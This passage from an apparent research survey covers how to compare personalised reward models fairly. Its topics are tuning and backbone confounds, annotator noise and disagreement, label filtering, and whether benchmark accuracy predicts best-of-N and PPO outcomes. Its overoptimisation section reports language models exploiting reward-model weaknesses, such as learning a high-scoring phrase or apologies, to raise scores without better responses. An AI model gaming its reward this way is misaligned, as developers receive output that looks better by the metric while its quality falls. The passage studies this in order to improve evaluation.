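| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7% | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Tulu 3 70B, example answers only | 66.2% | – | 72.2% |
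| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1% |

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same base model, which scores 64.9% with both datasets. Tulu's first training stage adds about 3 points and its later stages add another half a point. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 4 points higher than the final Tulu model. The type of further training can matter more than size, since the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scores slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model.

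Every backbone that Malik and colleagues trained separately on each dataset had a higher average score with the smaller one. Giving two methods the same number of pairs is therefore not enough to make their data equal. The data can also change which backbone scores higher. Llama Instruct beats Qwen by about 6 points with either dataset alone, but Qwen leads by half a point with both, so a team that tested only the Tulu data would choose the wrong backbone for the combined set.

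The effect of a second epoch depends on the learning rate. It raised the score by 2.9 and 3.5 points at the two lower rates but lowered it by 2.7 points at the highest. For Qwen, it raised the average by only 0.3 points, but the "ties" score rose by 15 points and "focus" by 13, while safety fell by nearly 10. A paper that reports only one domain could therefore show a large gain or a large loss from the same second epoch.

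Each score in the table is the best of several runs, chosen on the benchmark itself, so the scores are slightly too high. The researchers did most of their tuning on the first Tulu model and tried only a few promising settings on the 70-billion-parameter models. The extra tuning should have helped the first Tulu model, so its deficit against Llama Instruct is probably real and may be larger than reported. The exact gaps are less certain, since two pairs of runs with the same listed backbone, data, learning rate and number of epochs differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points, presumably because of the random seed.

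A larger backbone helps less on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues increased VRF's backbone from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 61.6%, and training took 5.5 times as long. Ryan and colleagues' pooled model did no better on PRISM with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion. PRISM participants' choices may be too inconsistent for a stronger model to predict much better. But Lee and colleagues used the same settings for all four backbone sizes they tested, and the larger models may have needed different ones.

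### Frozen and trained backbones

Two reward models with the same backbone can differ in how much of it the researchers train. The option that needs the least compute is to freeze the backbone, use it only to convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and train a small network on the embeddings. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning changes every weight.

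Group Preference Optimization uses a small network with frozen embeddings, but both Ryan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues compare it with a pooled model trained with LoRA. When Group Preference Optimization loses, as it does on TL;DR (59% against 64%), the cause may be the frozen backbone rather than its way of modelling users. Training the backbone can make a very large difference, as it did for PAL on the length-based TL;DR labels.

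Frozen embeddings are sometimes good enough, however. On PersonalLLM, Group Preference Optimization uses them and still beats the LoRA-trained pooled model by 81% to 74%. The difference in training makes this result more convincing, because it favored the pooled model. Training a pooled model on the same frozen embeddings would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the training in both cases, and it would take little compute because the embeddings already exist.

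The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning has a smaller effect, but many of the gains that papers report are also small. With the 0.6-billion-parameter backbone, VRF scores 60.9% on PRISM with LoRA and 61.8% with full fine-tuning, a difference about as large as VRF's lead over PAL.

### Compute at the time of judging

A reward model only has to read each response once, but an LLM judge may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a verdict, and researchers may run it several times and use the most common verdict. More computation usually improves the judge's verdicts, so the comparison partly measures how much computation each one used.

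Suppose an 8-billion-parameter reward model reads two responses of 500 tokens each. A judge of the same size reads the same 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000 more, and does this five times, for a total of 15,000 tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to tokens multiplied by parameters, so the judge needs about 15 times as much, and a 70-billion-parameter judge needs about 130 times as much. Malik and colleagues report that an average 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes to run on RewardBench 2. With 15 times the computation, the same test would take about two hours.

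Taking a majority vote over several calls can produce a large gain without any change to the judge. Suppose each call has an 80% chance of being right on seven-tenths of the pairs and a 40% chance on the rest. A single call is then right 68% of the time overall. A majority of five independent calls is right on 94% of the easier pairs and 32% of the harder ones, or 75.5% overall. With 25 calls, accuracy falls slightly to 74.6%, because the extra votes also make the judge more consistently wrong on the harder pairs. A paper that used five votes for its own judge and one for the baseline could report a 7.5-point gain even if the two judges were identical.

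There is a similar difference in Ryan and colleagues' comparison of personas with a plain judge. For each user, their method makes ten attempts to explain the user's earlier choices and keeps the one that best predicts a few held-back choices. It then selects example choices in the same way. They found that more attempts improve accuracy but take longer. The plain judge gets one standard prompt. Giving it the best of ten general prompts, selected on the same held-back choices, would show how much of the improvement comes from the selection.

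### What to hold equal

What the researchers need to keep equal depends on their claim:

| Claim | Keep the same | Allow to differ |
|---|---|---|
| The method is better | Training pairs, backbone and its training stage, share of weights trained, number of trials, compute per judgment | The settings that each search selects |
| The training data are better | Method, backbone, number of trials | Training pairs |
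| The model is the best available | Test pairs and information about the user | Everything else, with the cost reported |
| The method is cheaper | Accuracy or compute budget | Whichever of the two is being compared |

Lee and colleagues follow the first row in one important respect. VRF uses some of each user's choices as a reference, and they add the same choices to the baselines' training data for seen users. Their timings also clearly support the last row. Once the backbone has processed a new user's choices, VRF estimates that user's tastes in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, this step would take ten minutes with VRF and about 23 to 32 hours with the other methods. The saving would be useful even if the methods were equally accurate.

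Researchers who lack the compute to tune every baseline as thoroughly as their own method can divide the compute they have equally among the methods. Training VRF on PRISM with LoRA and the smallest backbone takes about 81 minutes, so a full search of 240 combinations would take about 13 days on the same hardware. The paper compares six trained methods. If each takes about as long to train, running 40 trials of each would also take about 13 days. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between settings, cutting VRF's search from 240 trials to 40 lowers its expected best score by only about one point, and tuning all six methods equally makes the comparison much more informative.

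A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning trials, over a range of settings that suits it. Giving every method the same settings would be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one may ruin another. A method with many settings may need more trials to find a good combination, but its users will face the same problem, so the comparison should count this as a disadvantage. If the method wins only after 100 trials, researchers can still report the win, along with the curve that shows how many trials it took.

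## How does annotator noise limit and bias the comparison?

Even when researchers tune and train every model fairly, they score the models against labels that may be wrong. If an annotator misreads a response or loses concentration and prefers the worse response, a model that picked the better one is marked wrong and a model that picked the worse one is marked right. Random errors make gaps between models look smaller than they are. Errors that many annotators share can do more damage, because they can make the worse model score higher.

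### The noise formula

Take a test set in which a random share *e* of the labels is wrong, and a model that picks the better response with probability *a*. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

When two models are compared, the first *e* cancels out and the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*.

Researchers can estimate *e* from how often annotators agree. Two annotators who make independent errors at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong:

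agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

1 − 2*e* = √(2 × agreement − 1)

With 73% agreement, √(2 × 0.73 − 1) is about 0.68, so each annotator is wrong about (1 − 0.68)/2, or 16%, of the time. The ceiling for a perfect model is therefore about 84%, rather than the 73% agreement rate. A model that scores 75% on such data predicts one annotator's labels better than another annotator would, but it has not outdone the annotators.

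In the earlier example with a 70 to 30 split of users, the perfect personalised model led the pooled one by 12 points. With 16% label errors, their scores would be 84% and 76%, reducing the lead to 8 points.

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Label errors make the split in McNemar's test more even without changing the number of pairs on which the models differ. The earlier split of 60 to 40 would become about 57 to 43, and *z* would fall from 2.0 to 1.4. To bring *z* back to 2.0, the researchers would need 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs, which is 2.2 times as many here.

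### How often annotators agree

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) gives a typical range of 60 to 75% for earlier studies and measured 74% in a mostly Chinese dataset. Quan concludes that at least 25% of labels in such data are noise, but this confuses disagreement with error. If two annotators agree 75% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 15% for each.

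All these rates come from comparing different people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same pairs again after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They picked the same response as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

| Data | Agreement | Score of a perfect model | A true 12-point gap appears as | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Quan's range | 60% | 72% | 5.4 points | 5.0 times as many |
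| Same person after three days | 68% | 80% | 7.2 points | 2.8 times |
| General instructions | 73% | 84% | 8.1 points | 2.2 times |
| Quan's own data | 74% | 85% | 8.3 points | 2.1 times |
| Summaries | 76% | 86% | 8.7 points | 1.9 times |

The 68% is a rough estimate. Its margin of error is about 11 points even if the 75 judgments are independent, and a person who called the pair a tie the second time counted as having changed their mind. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person.

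### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, but people make more errors when the two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, although with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues model a whole dataset by assuming that the values of responses follow a normal distribution and that annotators are more reliable when two responses differ more in value. Roughly tripling the spread of values raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. The same annotators will therefore produce noisier labels for two responses from one model than for responses from a good model and a bad one.

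Uneven noise can shrink a gap more than the average error rate suggests. In an invented example, half of the pairs are clear, with 5% wrong labels, and half are close, with 27%, so the average is again 16%. If model A beats model B by 20 points on the close pairs and ties with it on the clear ones, its true lead is 10 points. The formula predicts an observed lead of 6.8 points, but the observed lead is actually 4.6 because A's whole advantage is on the close pairs, where more labels are wrong.

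Uneven noise can also change the ranking. If A is 10 points better than B on the close pairs and 5 points worse on the clear ones, the noise erases A's true lead of 2.5 points. Slightly noisier labels on the close pairs would put B ahead.

The other assumption is that annotators err independently. If they share a bias, they agree on wrong labels, and the formula underestimates the error rate. If they have different tastes, they disagree even though each labels correctly, and the formula overestimates it.

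### Estimates of noise in public data

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that automatically flags a label when a model's predictions strongly contradict it.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
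| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF can hardly be the share of wrong comparisons. If it were, no model could match more than 61% of the labels, but the helpfulness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained matched 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels. A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues work with single responses instead of pairs. They list 321,600 items for HH-RLHF, about twice the number of pairs in the dataset, so the tool probably checked each response separately to see whether it looked like a chosen one. An annotator may choose a poor response because the alternative is even worse, and the tool would flag that label as an error.

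Low figures can also mislead, because the tool flags labels that are hard to predict, and an AI labeller that always makes the same mistake is easy to predict. The 6.1% for UltraFeedback therefore doesn't show that people would agree with 94% of its labels.

### Noise in the training labels

With unlimited training data, randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels would make a reward model less confident but wouldn't change which of two responses it ranks higher. If annotators prefer a response with probability P, flipping a fraction *e* of the labels changes this to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)P, which is still above 50% whenever P is. For example, flipping 30% of labels turns a probability of 90% into 66%.

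In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped training labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. They concluded that accuracy is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong. The models' confidence did move towards 50%, as the formula predicts.

Their own results are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but guessing, which is right half the time, would keep a large part of it. If the peak was 70%, a model that keeps 95% of it scores 66.5%, a modest loss, while one that keeps 79% scores about 55% and has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF.

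Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer dataset, HelpSteer2, in which annotators also record how strong each preference is. They replaced a share of the labels with random ones from a seven-step scale:

| Labels replaced | Direction reversed (calculated) | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
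| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The middle column is lower than the first because a random label often favors the right response by chance. With about a third of the preferences reversed and another 11% turned into ties, the model's score fell by 12 points, to 86% of its original value. That is within the range Shen and colleagues found, so the two experiments' results agree more closely than their conclusions do. Moving labels by a single step did little harm, and the scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. A single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it.

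Losses of 4 to 12 points are larger than most of the gains papers report. If a team cleans the labels for its own model and trains the baseline on the raw ones, the cleaning alone could explain its model's lead.

### Noise or taste?

A label that goes against the majority may be a mistake, or the annotator may simply have different taste. With only one label per pair, researchers cannot tell which. The table compares two imaginary populations that judge the same pair of responses, A and B:

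| | Everyone prefers A, 30% of labels are wrong | 70% of people prefer A, no label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in favour of A | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| The same person agrees on a second try | 58% | 100% |
| Most that personalisation could gain | 0 points | 30 points |

Asking more people doesn't help, because the first two rows are identical. Only asking the same person again separates the two cases.

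When noise and taste are both present, the two agreement rates together show how much of each there is. Let B be the agreement between different people, W the agreement of people with their own earlier choices, and *t* the probability that two people truly prefer the same response. If errors are random and equally common for everybody, then:

2*t* − 1 = (2B − 1) / (2W − 1)

If different people agree on 65% of pairs and each person repeats 80% of their choices, then *t*, the share of pairs on which two people have the same taste, is 75%, and each label has an 11% chance of being wrong. The agreement and repeat rates must come from the same pairs and people. Combining the 73% agreement rate for general instructions with the 68% repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an impossible *t* of 114%.

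Collecting judgments on many different pairs from each user can partly replace repeating the same pairs, since random errors rarely produce a consistent pattern over 20 or so pairs. But this reveals only tastes that affect multiple pairs. A stable opinion on a single topic would still look like noise, so the gain from personalisation on held-out pairs tends to understate how much people's tastes differ.

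Few preference datasets contain repeated items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some in PRISM, where participants occasionally typed the same prompt twice. In 20% of the 683 cases where one person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

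The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that in 57% the participant had no real preference, and that in 32% the participant had made up a preference on the spot. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure can't be applied to PRISM ratings as a whole. Ratings can also change when preferences don't, because PRISM participants rated several responses side by side. A greeting may have scored 10 next to better replies and 100 next to worse ones.

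### What models do when annotators disagree

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets whose labels had been public only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers call a pair contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% are. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

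To find out why annotators disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset. They judged that length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and errors in a response to only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste.

The number of contested pairs alone would not show that disagreement reflects taste rather than error. Even if every pair had one right answer, four annotators who each had a 16% chance of missing it would split on half of all pairs. No annotator labeled the same pair twice, so the case for taste rests on the researchers' reading of the examples. The strongest evidence is that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, which careless errors are less likely to produce.

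Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when annotators are split, as a good model should. Ordinary reward models produced score differences about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Using small score differences to identify strongly contested pairs gave an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

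LLM judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this weakness. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a range of values for each response. This model was right on 66.4% of individual labels in MultiPref, almost the same as the 66.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but it was better at finding contested pairs, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.46.

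Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, then compared the average estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Part of the gap arose because more of the prompts with several correct answers came from datasets the model had not trained on. On datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. Asking three annotators to guess what other people would choose is cheaper than collecting ten labels, but their guesses may be wrong in the same way.

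### Why noise favours the pooled model

A pooled model averages out label errors over thousands of pairs, while an individual model may have only seven. If each user favours the shorter response in 70% of pairs, an individual model that is trained on seven error-free choices and predicts the majority choice will get the direction of the user's preference wrong 13% of the time. With 16% label errors, this rises to 22%. A pooled model trained on 7,000 pairs will practically never get the direction wrong, with or without the errors. Noise therefore makes a tie between individual and pooled models more likely, even where users' preferences differ.

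One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each user's estimate towards the average for all users, and moves it further when the user has supplied little data. *PEBS* applies this idea to ratings. It starts with a pooled reward model and converts its scores into predicted ratings with a straight line for each rater. The line has a slope and an offset, since some people spread their ratings more widely or rate everything higher. For each of these two numbers, the method calculates:

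final estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average for all raters

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of raters' true offsets, and V is the variance of the offset estimated from a rater's own ratings. V falls as the rater gives more ratings. For example, if raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single ratings scatter by 25 points, five ratings give V = 25²/5 = 125 and ω = 100/225 = 0.44. If those five ratings average 18 points above the prediction for a typical rater, the method raises its predictions for this rater by 8 points. With the same average over 20 ratings, ω would be 0.76 and the method would raise its predictions by 14 points.

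On PRISM, fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the typical prediction error by 7.0% compared with one line for everybody, and shrinkage reduced it by 8.6%. The difference matters most for raters with little data. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while shrinkage did worse than the shared line with about three ratings but beat it from five on. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. People with unusual habits and few ratings are most at risk, because the method moves their lines furthest towards the average.

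Pairwise accuracy was 68.3% with and without shrinkage, because the order of each rater's predictions stayed the same. The offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, which was most of the gain. *PEBS* is therefore good evidence that people use rating scales differently, but not that they prefer different responses. To improve pairwise accuracy, researchers would have to apply shrinkage to something that can change the order, such as how much weight each rater gives to length.

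### Filtering by agreement

Researchers often remove doubtful labels before they train or test. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. Quan had a language model label each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, partly to remove close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its model only on strong preferences, which leaves 291 of 821 judgments.

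Removing pairs on which different people disagree favours pooling, because it removes the cases in which personalisation could help. In the earlier 70 to 30 example, users disagree on 40% of pairs. If three random users label every pair without errors and the researchers keep only unanimous verdicts, all of the agreed pairs survive but only 37% of the disputed ones. The survivors also mostly follow the majority:

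| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed pairs in the test set | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the best pooled model | 88% | 98.6% |
| Most that personalisation could gain | 12 points | 1.4 points |

A paper that used the filtered set would conclude that users hardly differ.

Dropping pairs with similar average ratings has much the same effect. When two responses are about equally good, a small difference in taste decides which one a person prefers. If the difference in value varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, then 31% of users go against the majority when the average difference is 0.5, but 2% do when it is 2. Dropping ties also removes the mild preferences of people who would have chosen differently if forced to pick.

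Filtering by each person's own consistency or strength of preference is safer. It removes many random errors but keeps pairs on which two people firmly disagree. The result then applies only to clear preferences, so a paper should report both how many pairs it dropped and the accuracy on the full set.

### When annotators share a bias

Collecting more data overcomes random noise, but it makes a result based on shared bias look more certain. In this invented example, all annotators wrongly prefer the longer response in 20% of pairs. Model A ignores length, while model B has learned the annotators' bias:

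| | Correct on soundly labelled pairs (80%) | Correct on wrongly labelled pairs (20%) | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Model B | 85% | 20% | 72% | 84% |

Model A is 8 points better, but on the test set it scores 16 points behind. The annotators agree on every pair, so the noise formula would give an error rate of zero.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a bias of this kind in automatic labels. Its 87 participants compared ordinary chatbot responses with personalized ones, which drew on stored facts about them. When the chatbot had standard instructions, participants preferred the personalized response in 39% of cases and the ordinary one in 42%, and called the rest ties. LLM judges and existing reward models chose the personalized response much more often than the participants did. If a language model had labelled the test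 set, a reward model that favours any mention of personal details would have had an unfair advantage.

Inconsistent annotators can also skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the choice of whom to exclude can change which answers count as correct, and so which model wins.

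Asking the same annotators the same questions again cannot expose a bias they share, because they will repeat their mistakes. Researchers need labels for some of the pairs from a different source, such as experts who check the facts or the model's intended users. The same is true of test sets labelled by a language model.

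## Does the model that wins the comparison work better in use?

Developers want a reward model whose scores lead to better responses from the language model, not just one with high pairwise accuracy. When the reward model only selects among finished responses, higher accuracy usually leads to better responses. When developers use its scores to train the language model, accuracy helps them rule out bad reward models but is a poor guide for choosing among decent ones.

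### Selection and training

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model as it is, while reinforcement learning changes it. The studies below mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It tries to maximise:

average score − β × KL

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The setting β determines how strongly PPO penalises this movement. Without a penalty, the model may drift towards odd text that the reward model scores highly.

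Best-of-N also favours responses that the original model rarely writes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use the standard formula for this:

KL of best-of-N = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for 16 responses, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,024.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring response, so rare errors at the top of the score range matter far more than in a test on pairs. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in a hundred is poor and contains a phrase that earns a very high score. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the model still ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. But one of these poor responses wins 15% of the time with 16 candidates, and 47% of the time with 64. Reinforcement learning can do even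 more damage, because it can teach the language model to use the phrase in every response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Overoptimisation means optimising for a reward model's score past the point where the responses stop improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it without human annotators, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains their set-up. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the training pairs for a smaller one. The researchers then optimise against the smaller model and check the results with the gold one. The smaller model's scores keep rising, while the gold scores rise at first and then often fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem.

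For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve, where *d* is the square root of KL:

gain in gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Which of two reward models is better can therefore depend on N, the number of candidates. If one has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 0.2, and the other has *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.3, the second gives a larger gain with 16 candidates (1.08 against 0.99) but a smaller one with 1,024 (1.14 against 1.25). *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), by Wen, Lou and colleagues, reports only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the performance of the trained language model. Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently under heavy optimisation.

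The spread of scores matters for reinforcement learning too, although it makes no difference to accuracy or best-of-N. In a simplified version of the training, the push that each response receives is proportional to:

probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

If a reward model gives all of a language model's responses similar scores, each training update is small and the language model learns slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that this happens however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory.

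For example, suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A reward model that scores the correct solution 1 and everything else 0 never scores a wrong answer above the correct one, but the variance of its scores is only 0.001. Another reward model gives half of the failed attempts 0.5 because they look promising. Some of that credit is undeserved, but the variance is about 0.06, so the language model gets a much stronger signal early in training. The variance also depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one language model can give another almost nothing to learn from, as Razin and colleagues showed.

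Training a chatbot with a reward model produces responses unlike those in the test set. *CHARM* (2025) compares the average scores that reward models give chatbots with the chatbots' ratings from Chatbot Arena users. The two mostly agree, but some chatbots score higher than their ratings justify, all of which had gone through preference optimisation. Developers use reward models for this kind of training, so a reward model may become less reliable as the training proceeds.

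Researchers have tried to make reward models more robust to such problems. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* proposes pushing the scores in each training batch to add up to zero, which discourages extreme values. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained reward models for robustness and used them to align language models. The responses of these language models won up to 59% of comparisons with responses from models aligned using an ordinary reward model.

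### RewardBench 2 and the 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these checks. They used the version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on example answers to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. Among the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best predictor of that quality.

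That is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for best-of-N sampling. However, the researchers deliberately chose a weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that choosing among 16 mattered less. A developer with a strong model may therefore gain less from a better reward model. The correlation also depends on including some poor reward models. For the 17 that Malik and colleagues also used in PPO, the published scores correlate at 0.92 with best-of-N results, but at 0.66 without the three worst.

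In the PPO experiment, the same Tulu model was the starting point for every run, and its average score on nine tests was 54.1. The table groups the 17 reward models by how well they matched it:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
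| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine well-matched models differed by as much as 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their results after PPO were almost the same. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selecting responses, but PPO with it raised the language model's score by only 0.4 points.

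The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72 across all 17 models, but about −0.72 when the three poor ones are excluded. The benchmark identifies reward models bad enough to do harm, but among the other 14, the higher-scoring ones tended to do worse because they were built on a different backbone.

Two of the runs used reward models with the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs but different backbones, Tulu and Llama Instruct. The Tulu version scored 5 points lower on the benchmark and 5.9 points higher after PPO. Pairs of reward models with identical listed settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points after PPO, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 5.9-point gap. The gap arose even though both backbones descend from the same base version of Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as Tulu,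 so the experiment doesn't show what happens with less closely related backbones.

The cause is also unclear. The Llama-based reward models may score Tulu's responses less reliably, or their scores may suit the PPO settings less well. Tripling a reward model's scores has the same effect as dividing β by three, so the same β can be too high for one reward model and too low for another. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But that reduction is equivalent to multiplying the scores by only about 1.5, and the scales of two reward models could differ by more.

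### What this means for off-the-shelf baselines

Suppose a team builds a reward model on the same backbone as its chatbot, then trains one copy of the chatbot with that reward model and another with a leading off-the-shelf one. If the team's reward model wins, the win may be due entirely to the matching backbone rather than the team's method. In the experiment above, a plain Bradley-Terry model on the matching backbone would have beaten a stronger off-the-shelf model by several points.

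Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the best reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. For a fairer baseline, the team can likewise train a reward model from the chatbot's backbone on the off-the-shelf model's public data, and add a pooled model trained on the team's own pairs. Best-of-N results for the original off-the-shelf model are also worth reporting, because a mismatch seems to matter much less in best-of-N sampling.

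If the claim is only that the new reward model is the best one available for this chatbot, it is fair to count the mismatch against the off-the-shelf model, since anyone who downloads that model to use with this chatbot will have the same mismatch.

### Human votes on trained chatbots

The tests in Malik and colleagues' experiment mostly have checkable answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead asked Chatbot Arena users which trained chatbot they preferred, to find out which results on the PPE benchmark predict success. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models each ranked them. For every prompt, a reward model's top-ranked response became the chosen response, and one at a random rank became the rejected response. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's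 pairs, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without using scores during training. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

The best copy got an Arena score of 1,216, against 1,178 for the original Llama, so users would prefer the copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, while the copy trained with the 8-billion-parameter version of Athene came second, at 1,209.

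Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. When the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots in the right order predicted almost nothing about the outcome, and scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with it.

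With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 12,190 votes make each chatbot's score more precise, but they do not add reward models. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories, so the highest correlation is partly due to chance. With nine reward models, a metric with no predictive value would have a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 in 5% of cases.

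The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, especially since the researchers chose reward models that already did well on it. When scores fall within such a narrow range, even a useful benchmark can appear uninformative. The vote-based part of PPE also had an advantage, because its pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

### Which test pairs predict performance?

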